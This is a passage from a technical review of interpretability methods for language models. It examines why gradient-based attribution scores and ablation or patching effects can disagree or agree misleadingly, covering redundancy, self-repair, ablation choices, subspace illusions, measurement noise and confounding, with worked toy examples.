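The median error used for the correction has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When it came from the high-scoring neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the errors, because a component tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% for one model on the indirect object task.

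*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains scores directly instead of estimating the effect of each component. The scores are trained so that the model still works when only the top-scoring components are intact, whatever their number. The method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its ranking differs from those of gradient methods mainly in the MLPs, where attribution patching failed in GPT-2 Large. Since its scores reflect how components work together, they needn't correlate well with the effects of patching each one alone.

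### Reading a low correlation

A low correlation between gradient-based scores and intervention effects means the scores estimated those components' effects poorly. It isn't evidence that the components are unimportant. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, r was 0.006 with one estimation method and 0.956 with another, although the patching effects were the same. The same applies to the near-zero correlation for the robot model π0.5.

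If a component has not been patched, a failed estimate is not evidence for or against a large effect. A low score may mean that the effect is small or that saturation hides it. Researchers can check by patching a random sample of low-scoring components, or by computing the reliability score for all of them, with absolute error bounds where the estimate is zero. If the patching effects are also small, gradient saturation does not explain the low scores, though the model may still rely on a component if another can compensate for it.

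## When the intervention effect itself misstates reliance

The measured effect of an intervention depends on the particular change made to the model. It can be near zero for a component the model relies on heavily, or large for one that plays little part in the behaviour. Researchers who check attribution scores against interventions nevertheless treat the measured effect as the truth.

### Two redundant components

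Suppose three components have activations a = b = c = 1 and the output is

M = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c

Setting either a or b to zero does not change the output, because the other alone is enough to reach the cap of 1. Their gradients are also zero, because a + b = 2 is above the cap.

| Removed | Score (gradient × activation) | Effect (drop in output) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |
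| a and b | 0 (sum of the two scores) | 1 |

Across the three single components, r is 1 and the effect-size error is 0. Yet neither the scores nor the effects capture the model's largest dependence, its need for either a or b. Because both share this error, no measure of agreement between them can reveal it.

The result depends on the starting values. If a and b both start at zero, restoring either one raises the output by 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an OR gate and contrasts it with an AND gate, such as min(a, b), where the output needs both inputs. It proves that patching corrupted activations into a clean run can't recover complete OR gates, and that patching clean activations into a corrupted run can't recover complete AND gates. Most methods for finding circuits patch in corrupted activations, so they tend to miss redundancy. Testing whether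 a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour won't reveal the omission either, because a circuit with only one branch of an OR gate can still pass.

### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates one component of a language model, later components often change their output and make up for part of the loss. Researchers first described this *self-repair* in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where three attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

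McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and the total effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated weakly except in the late layers. After an ablation, a later attention layer often added more to the preferred token's logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

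If self-repair restored exactly 70% of every component's effect, each measured effect would be only 30% of its true size, but r and ρ would not change. Self-repair lowers the correlation only when the fraction restored differs between components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found large differences between attention heads' direct effects and the effects of ablating them. They ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear correlation between direct effect and ablation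 effect, and some ablations improved the prediction.

Part of this needs no backup component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

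Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and ablating it changes the normalisation scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

### Standing opposition between components

More recent work by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suggests that much of the apparent compensation for an ablation is part of the model's ordinary operation. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other during normal runs, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly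 in proportion. Ablating a layer therefore also removes the correction that would have followed it. This can't explain every case, because the pattern is absent in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

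E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 when the core has its normal activation and −1 when it has its activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer. For 68 of the 81 directions, the slope γ differed reliably from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because their contribution rose as the core's signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

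The redundant pair above follows the same kind of law. For any a between 0 and 1, removing b lowers the output by 1 − a, so the effect falls linearly as a increases and reaches zero at a = 1. A component can therefore look dormant in the normal run even if no switch turns it on when another component fails.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied one task at one token and chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false". Three of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small did not follow the law. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, so its share seems to depend on the task and the intervention.

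Whether a model relies on a component that others can replace depends on what "rely" means. The name movers supply the answer in an ordinary run of GPT-2 Small, though the model could still mostly produce it without them. A small ablation effect is evidence that a component isn't necessary, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Removing one part before testing another

A researcher can expose redundancy by removing one component first. In the three-component example, b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is gone. Gong and colleagues use this increase as a score. They remove a chosen set of components, ablate each remaining one, and subtract the size of its effect in the intact model from the size of its new effect. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In that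 case, no score based on those three quantities can distinguish the two, however exactly it predicts the intervention effect.

On the indirect object task, they removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model and 60% for single ablations. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

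The method requires a researcher to know which components to remove first. The heads of GPT-2 Small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far more, so searching blindly for redundancy soon becomes impractical.

### What each kind of ablation measures

Suppose a component always adds between 4 and 6 to the output, with an average of 5, and that it adds 5.2 on the current prompt and 4.8 on a contrasting prompt.

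| Ablation | Replacement | Drop in output | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.2 | Everything the component writes, including what it writes on every prompt |
| Mean | 5 | 0.2 | How far this prompt differs from the average |
| Resampled | A value from a random prompt | −0.8 to 1.2 | The result of giving the component unrelated text |
| Counterfactual | 4.8 | 0.4 | The difference between the two prompts |

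All four numbers are correct, but only the last isolates the difference between the two prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another replacement value, the constant that best preserves the model's performance. The effect is then the loss that remains with that constant in place.

A replacement value can also put the model in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose an activation a is −1 or 1 equally often, and later layers compute the output M = a². Resampling a never changes the output, but mean ablation sets a to 0, a value it never takes, and lowers the output from 1 to 0. This large effect comes from the unfamiliar state, since the output is the same whether a is −1 or 1.

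Zero ablation carries a similar risk because later components depend on a shared residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant later ones outside their normal range, while mean ablation preserves the component's usual output. In that study, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zero-ablating one head that Rushing and Nanda examined sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only normalisation could have caused the increase, because no other component came after that head.

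Noise in the input similarly distorts patching effects. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping key words for similar ones or by adding random noise to the vectors of those words. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. In GPT-2 Small, noise made a head that helps with the indirect object task appear to hurt it. They recommend swapping words, which leaves the model with a normal prompt.

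The dose scale used by Ahmad and colleagues shows how an ablation can strengthen a signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. At the midpoint, 2, the neuron gives no information about the answer. For a true statement, setting the activation to zero moves it past both the midpoint and the value for false statements, to a dose of −2. For a false statement, it moves the activation further from the value for true statements and raises the dose from 1 to 2, so an ablation meant to remove the neuron's contribution doubles its evidence that the statement is false. The ablation effects on the two kinds of statement would have opposite signs, and averaging them would hide most of what the neuron does.

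Large effects can also come from components that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLPs chosen by EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others did. For circuits chosen by relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The conclusions also held under mean ablation, so the unusual states that zero ablation causes are unlikely to fully explain the results. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific. An ablation study that measures only one task can't distinguish components specific to that task from components that many tasks use.

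### Patching a single direction

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this can create an effect that patching the whole activation doesn't have. Suppose an activation has two numbers (p, q), and the output depends only on q.

| Run | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 0) | 0 |
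| Prompt B | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| B with the whole activation from A | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B patched along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The direction p is *disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output. The direction q is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but never changes. When researchers patch along the diagonal, the difference in p determines how far the activation moves, and part of that movement is along q. This is a particular risk when they train a direction to have the largest possible effect. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the patch with the largest effect weights p and q equally.

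*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar case on the indirect object task. Patching one direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. Checking the size of the edit wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a patch along one direction is never larger than a patch of the whole activation.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated the directions.

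A rotated version of the example supports the objection to the definition. Let the output be the sum of two neurons, with activations (1, −1) on prompt A and (−1, 1) on prompt B. The sum is 0 on both prompts. Patching only the first neuron from A into B gives (1, 1) and an output of 2, while patching both neurons has no effect. The mathematics is the same as before, but here it is sensible to conclude that the first neuron pushes the output up and the second cancels it. Components that offset each other in real models would produce this result.

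If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component, that is a warning sign but not proof of an error. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues considered valid also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Researchers need further evidence that the model uses the direction, such as separate components that write to it or read from it.

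### Testing scores on random sets

Instead of removing components one at a time, researchers can remove many random sets and check whether the scores predict the results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use this test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), for parts of a prompt. The same procedure works for components:

1. Choose m random sets of components to keep, and ablate the rest.
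2. Measure the output for each set.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the components in each set.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the m sums and the m outputs.

The three-component example has only eight possible sets, so a linear fit can use the outputs from all of them. The table compares the original scores with those from this fit, which splits the credit for the redundant pair equally.

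| Scores for a, b and c | r with single ablation effects | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | −1 | 0.81 |

The scores that match single-ablation effects perfectly do worse on random sets than scores whose correlation with those effects is −1. Researchers who looked only at single ablations would therefore choose the wrong method for finding what the model relies on.

LDS is only a partial remedy because additive scores can't represent redundancy exactly. The output is the same with a alone, with b alone and with both, but nonzero scores can't give the same total in all three cases. The fitted scores predict that removing a alone would lower the output by 0.5, but removing it would change nothing.

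The test also depends on how many components each set removes. If each component has a 10% chance of removal, only 1% of sets remove both members of a redundant pair, and the scores of 0 look nearly correct. With a 50% chance, a quarter of sets remove both. Larger groups are harder to detect. Even at 50%, only 1 in 2,048 sets would remove all three name movers and all eight backups in GPT-2 Small. Removing half of a model's heads would also disrupt it far more than deleting half the sentences in a prompt.

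Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use random ablations to improve the scores. They learn one coefficient for each attention head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicts how removing parts of the prompt changes the response. On new examples, these scores were about as reliable as those from methods that run many ablations on every example. A plain average of the attention weights was often inaccurate.

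### Anthropic's validation of attribution graphs

An intervention's effect can also agree with an attribution score because both rest on the same simplification. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, discusses this problem openly, which makes its validation a useful example.

They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph in which each edge is the source feature's activation times a fixed connection strength. To keep the connections linear, they froze the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. They measured the total influence of one feature on another by taking absolute edge weights, scaling each feature's incoming edges to add up to 1, and summing over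 all paths:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of scaled edges. If feature F has an edge of 0.6 to G, G has an edge of 0.5 to H, and F has a direct edge of 0.1 to H, then F's influence on H is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

On 20 prompts in an 18-layer model, the researchers ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's output as a KL divergence. They then calculated how well three predictors correlated with that change, using Pearson correlations on logarithmic scales. Total influence on the output had the strongest correlation, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. This is good evidence that the indirect paths carry information, since a score that merely reflected how active each feature was would not have beaten activation itself. But because KL divergence has no sign, the correlations don't show whether the scores predict the direction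 of each effect.

They then tested influence between features, also on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature and measured the magnitude of the relative change in later features. The average Spearman correlation between influence and these changes was 0.72, the figure that Mazur and colleagues later used as a benchmark for their image generator.

The intervention method itself produced some of this agreement. To ablate a feature, the researchers calculated new MLP outputs for its layer and the next two, and held those outputs fixed while the rest of the model ran. A later feature that reads from within this range can receive only the direct effect, which is the same linear connection already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and are guaranteed when the target feature reads from the last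 patched layer. Indirect effects are the real test. If F excites G and G excites H in the graph, the method nearly guarantees the effect of F on G, but the effect on H could fail to appear.

The guaranteed pairs are probably a minority. If features were spread evenly over the transcoder's 17 layers, 23% of the feature pairs in different layers would be at most two layers apart (31 of 136 layer pairs). But strong connections may be more common at short distances, and a single correlation over all pairs can't show how well the graph predicts the pairs that aren't guaranteed. Calculating a separate correlation for each distance would show this.

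In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the linear version behind the graph, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two sets of results was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. The results differed considerably more in later layers, especially in magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues describe their predictions as reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream.

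Freezing attention causes a more basic problem. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head supplies the next word, "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the head attended to that token. The interventions freeze the same attention patterns, so they can't detect the missing step either. Repeating the ablations without freezing attention would test for such omissions.

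The individual case studies are also less precise than the correlation may suggest. Setting a feature to zero often changed the model's prediction too little, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In their example of a made-up acronym, they had to set one group of features to −5 times its original value before it clearly affected the answer. They also chose the range of layers with the strongest effect for each group. Such experiments can confirm the direction of a predicted effect, but they provide little evidence about whether the graph predicts its size correctly.

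### Noise in scores and effects

Random measurement error lowers a correlation even when the underlying agreement is perfect. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that would recur if the researcher repeated it, for instance with new prompts or new replacement values. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability_x · reliability_y)

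If the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the effects have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 1 would appear as an observed correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.50 / 0.69 = 0.72.

Resampled ablation is especially noisy because each replacement comes from a different prompt, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts. Averaging k independent measurements raises reliability from R to kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]. Using four times as many replacements would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.86 and the ceiling on the correlation from 0.69 to 0.83. A researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the prompts or replacements in half, correlating the results from the two halves, and applying this formula to that correlation with k = 2.

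The correction can mislead if the errors aren't independent. When a researcher computes scores and effects on the same few prompts, an unusual prompt can raise both, and the observed correlation may exceed the supposed ceiling. Dividing by the square root would then inflate the correlation further. Using different prompts for the scores and the effects avoids this problem.

Disagreement between attribution methods also limits how well their scores can correlate with intervention effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 between EAP-IG and relevance patching scores on the same examples. If two sets of scores have that correlation with each other and both have correlation r with the intervention effects, then 2r² − 1 can't exceed 0.36, so r is at most 0.82. At least one of two such methods must therefore get a fair part of the ranking of intervention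 effects wrong.

More data reduces random error but not the errors caused by redundancy or self-repair. In the three-component example, ablating a gives an effect of exactly 0 every time, even though the model needs either a or b.

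## Correlated features and common causes

A component's activation can track a behaviour it doesn't influence because both depend on the same property of the prompt, as with the two identical neurons in the earlier toy model. For example, a feature for French text and a feature for accented letters tend to be active on the same prompts, whichever of them the model uses. Similarly, if a third property, such as activation size, raises both attribution scores and intervention effects across components, the two will correlate even if the scores contain no other information about the effects.

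### A feature that the model never reads

Suppose that two features, u and w, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation across prompts is 0.9. The model reads only u, and its output is

M = 0.8u + 0.6e

where e stands for everything else that affects the output. It also has variance 1 and is unrelated to both features.

| | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.80 | 0.72 |
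| Mean output for the lowest tenth of the feature's values | −1.40 | −1.26 |
| Mean output for the highest tenth | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| Gradient of the output | 0.8 | 0 |
| Drop in output when ablation removes an activation of 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

With enough prompts, a binned plot of the output against w is a smooth rising line, almost as steep as the one for u. But ablating w does not change the output. A gradient-based score would also be zero for w, so the risk is greatest with observational scores, such as correlations, probe weights and differences in average activation.

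A *partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third one predicts linearly:

r_wM·u = (r_wM − r_wu · r_uM) / √[(1 − r_wu²)(1 − r_uM²)]

Here the numerator is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, as it should be for an unused feature. Controlling for u works only if the researcher has thought of it and measured it well. If the measurement of u has a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.35, and w again appears to matter.

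A partial correlation of zero doesn't prove that w is unused, either. Suppose instead that w sits in an early layer and the model computes u from it, as 0.9w plus unrelated noise. All three correlations are the same as before, so the partial correlation is still zero, but ablating w when it equals 2 now lowers the output by 1.44, because u falls too. If the data are normally distributed, the activations and outputs of the two models have the same joint distribution, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the models, but ablating w can.

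### Shared causes across components

Activation size is an obvious confounder when the intervention is zero ablation. Write a for the size of a component's activation, g for the size of its gradient and h for the actual effect per unit of activation. The score is then a·g and the effect is a·h. Suppose that a, g and h are all unrelated, so the gradient contains no information about the effect. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between score and effect is still

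r = V_a / (V_a + V_g)

where V_a is the variance of log a, and V_g is the variance of both log g and log h. This is 0.5 if the two variances are equal and 0.8 if V_a is four times as large. But activation size alone would correlate with the effect at √[V_a / (V_a + V_g)], which is 0.71 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Comparing the score with this *size-only baseline* shows that the gradient made the prediction worse. The edit-size control in the moral-judgement study by Im and colleagues served the same purpose.

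Removing a larger activation makes a larger change, so activation size isn't a spurious predictor here. The baseline tests whether the attribution score adds any predictive information beyond size alone.

Pooling components from different layers can reverse a correlation, just as pooling two heads did in an earlier example. Suppose three components in an early layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and effects of 3, 2 and 1, while three in a late layer have scores of 7, 8 and 9 and effects of 9, 8 and 7. Across all six, r is 50/58 = 0.86, but within each layer it is −1. Subtracting each layer's mean score and mean effect first also gives −1. The pooled correlation is useful for deciding where in the network to look, but a researcher who chose the highest-scoring components within a single layer would do worse than by picking at random.

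| Confounder | How it can raise both scores and effects | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | Zero ablation makes a larger change to a larger activation, and gradient times activation grows with it | Compare the score with size alone, or use the partial correlation given log size |
| Layer | Components in some layers have more influence on the output | Compute r in each layer, or subtract the layer means |
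| Token position | The prediction comes directly from the last token's vector | Analyse the last token separately from earlier ones |
| Token frequency | A feature for a common word is active more often, which raises its average score and its average effect | Compare features that are active equally often, or average only over tokens where each is active |

Splitting the data into groups, or *stratifying*, makes no assumption about the shape of the relation but needs enough components in every group. Partial correlation uses all the data at once but removes only linear relations.

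### Feature discovery scores

Researchers often use correlation to find sparse autoencoder features for a behaviour, then steer or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined this practice in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and finding the last letter of a word. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer, in standard deviations.

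For each feature, they fitted a regression line that predicts the output from how far the final token's activation points in the feature's direction. They compared its slope with the attribution score, which for steering is the average gradient in that direction, and proved that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

regression prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

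The *Stein residual* is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's local sensitivity. It can be nonzero when the response is curved. The *edit-gradient covariance* is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity from prompt to prompt. This covariance can matter for ablation but is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time.

When w is one unit higher, u is 0.9 higher on average, so the average change in (w, u) is (1, 0.9). Steering w by one unit adds only (1, 0). The *omitted-variable term* is the dot product of the difference, (0, 0.9), and the gradient, (0, 0.8), which is 0.72. This term accounts for the whole slope of the regression line for w, since the true effect of steering w is zero.

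In the real models, the slopes were far too large. For features that Guo and colleagues had chosen using FDFI, an importance measure designed for correlated inputs, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model. Correlated activations were only part of the reason. The omitted-variable term was typically 41% to 59% as large as the slope, and the Stein residual was typically 58% to 92% as large.

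These figures come from comparisons within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts for a task, differences between the groups accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of the slope. Without stratification, the slope would therefore have mostly reflected differences in the prompts' answers and lengths.

They then steered 380 feature-task combinations, this time choosing the features with the steepest slopes. For small steps, the attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases and was almost exactly the right size, while the slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The near-perfect agreement between attribution and measured effect is unsurprising, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

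Attributions predicted the effects of larger steps less accurately. When the step equalled a feature's maximum activation, the effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of the features chosen by FDFI. When the step was five times as large, this rose to 65% to 74% of the features. Some steering experiments, including one in *Circuit Tracing*, make comparably large changes.

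Ablation gave similar results. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression's range is below chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token. The Pearson correlations between predicted and actual effects are not affected by this scoring rule. Averaged over tasks, they were between 0.57 and 0.97 for gradients and between −0.05 and 0.42 for the regression.

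In a final comparison, they selected up to ten features per task by attribution or by correlation and ablated each set on new prompts. The table gives the average size of the effect in standard deviations.

| Model | Features selected by attribution | Features selected by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.467 | 0.071 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.511 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.165 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.310 | 0.125 |

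Attribution did better in all 28 combinations of model and task. Part of the margin probably comes from the selection rule. The attribution rule searched for the set with the largest combined effect, whereas the correlation rule ignored signs and could pick features whose effects cancel. Attribution's average advantage over features selected by FDFI was 0.49, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 1.44.

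One prompt illustrates the difference for single features. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is not additional evidence.

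### SHAP scores

SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods, scores a feature by the average change in a prediction when the feature is added to each possible set of other features. The researcher must decide what values to give the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two main choices. The *interventional* version draws the missing values from a reference set, regardless of the values of the features that are present. The *conditional* version uses values that typically occur with those present values. The two versions agree only if the features are independent.

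On a prompt where u and w are both 2 and e is 0, the output is 1.6. In the interventional version, adding w never changes the prediction, so w gets 0 and u gets 1.6. In the conditional version, knowing that w is 2 raises the expected value of u to about 1.8 and the expected output from 0 to 1.44. Once u is known, adding w changes nothing. w therefore gets the average of 1.44 and 0, which is 0.72, or 45% of the output, even though the model never reads w. The remaining 0.88 goes to u.

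The interventional version doesn't help if the explained model was learned from correlations. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive from the sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small. They scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's prediction, then steered the feature in GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". A probe trained on u and w could put weight on w, and SHAP would correctly show that the probe uses it.

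For a small neural probe with 116 features, the rank correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient score were 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the signed effects ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, none of them significant. Agreement between attribution methods was therefore a poor guide to their agreement with interventions. SHAP may still have described the probe accurately, because the interventions were run on a different model.

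The study also contains a clear case of confounding by activity. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores computed for that sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. The table shows the average rank correlation between each type of score and the size of the ablation effects for the neural probe.

| Features compared | Scores for the sentence | Averaged scores |
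|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Only those active in the sentence | 0.077 | 0.371 |

Features with high average scores are often inactive in a given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Sentence-level scores seemed far better than averaged scores mainly because they reflected which features were active. Among active features, the averaged scores were the better predictor. Sentence-level scores still predicted the direction of effects better, but their correlation was only 0.09, compared with −0.44 for the averaged scores.

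### Geometric matches between features

Cosine similarity can also mislead when researchers pool different sources. They often count a known feature as found if one of a sparse autoencoder's directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's true direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this criterion in a small artificial network that represents 22 known features well. He trained a good autoencoder and a deliberately weak one, matched each true feature to its closest counterpart, and ablated that counterpart. The *specificity* of the ablation is the drop in the target's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

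Across both autoencoders, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657. Yet 17 of the 22 matches in the weak autoencoder were *inert*, meaning that the matched feature was never active when its target was present, so ablating it had no effect. The abstract overstates this result by saying that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar were inert. The 77% is 17 out of all 22 matches, and only one of the 17 passed the bar. Most of the other 16 were also poor matches by the geometric test.

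When Bal retrained both autoencoders with fully reproducible code, 18 matches in the weak one passed the threshold, and 3 of those were inert. In the good one, all 22 matches passed, and 2 were inert. He also computed the correlation separately for each autoencoder, excluding inert matches, and got 0.859 for the good one (95% interval 0.68 to 0.94, by the Fisher formula) and 0.471 for the weak one (0.00 to 0.77). Pooling the two had hidden this difference. The pooled correlation may also have partly reflected autoencoder quality, since the good autoencoder tended to have both closer matches and more specific effects.

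The two inert matches in the good autoencoder had cosine similarities above 0.999. In each case, two true features pointed in opposite directions, and the autoencoder represented both with a single feature. That feature can activate in only one of the two directions, but the usual test ignores the sign of the similarity and counts it as a match for both true features. Steering it in the negative direction still produced the other true feature's output. The match would therefore look useless in an ablation but excellent in a steering experiment.

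### Predictors of steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of activations that predict how well steering works. They used six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Each steering vector μ was the difference between the average activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference between the two answers against steering strength. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of μ divided by the total variance within the two groups.

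Across datasets and layers, r was 0.76. They then controlled for dataset and for layer, one at a time:

| Predictor | r, controlling for dataset | r, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment of single examples with μ | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the differences between examples span. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.16 and 0.39 in individual models but nearly disappeared after controlling for layer, so intrinsic dimension was probably a proxy for depth. The signal-to-noise ratio passed both tests.

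The length of μ is another possible confounder. If researchers don't rescale steering vectors to a common length, a longer μ both raises the signal-to-noise ratio and makes each unit of steering strength a bigger change. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because the alignment measure doesn't depend on it and does almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that "an unknown third variable" could explain the correlation.

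### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

Developers of editing methods such as ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. If a model stores a fact in one layer, they reasoned, that layer seemed the natural place to change it. Causal tracing here means activation patching on prompts with noise added to the subject.

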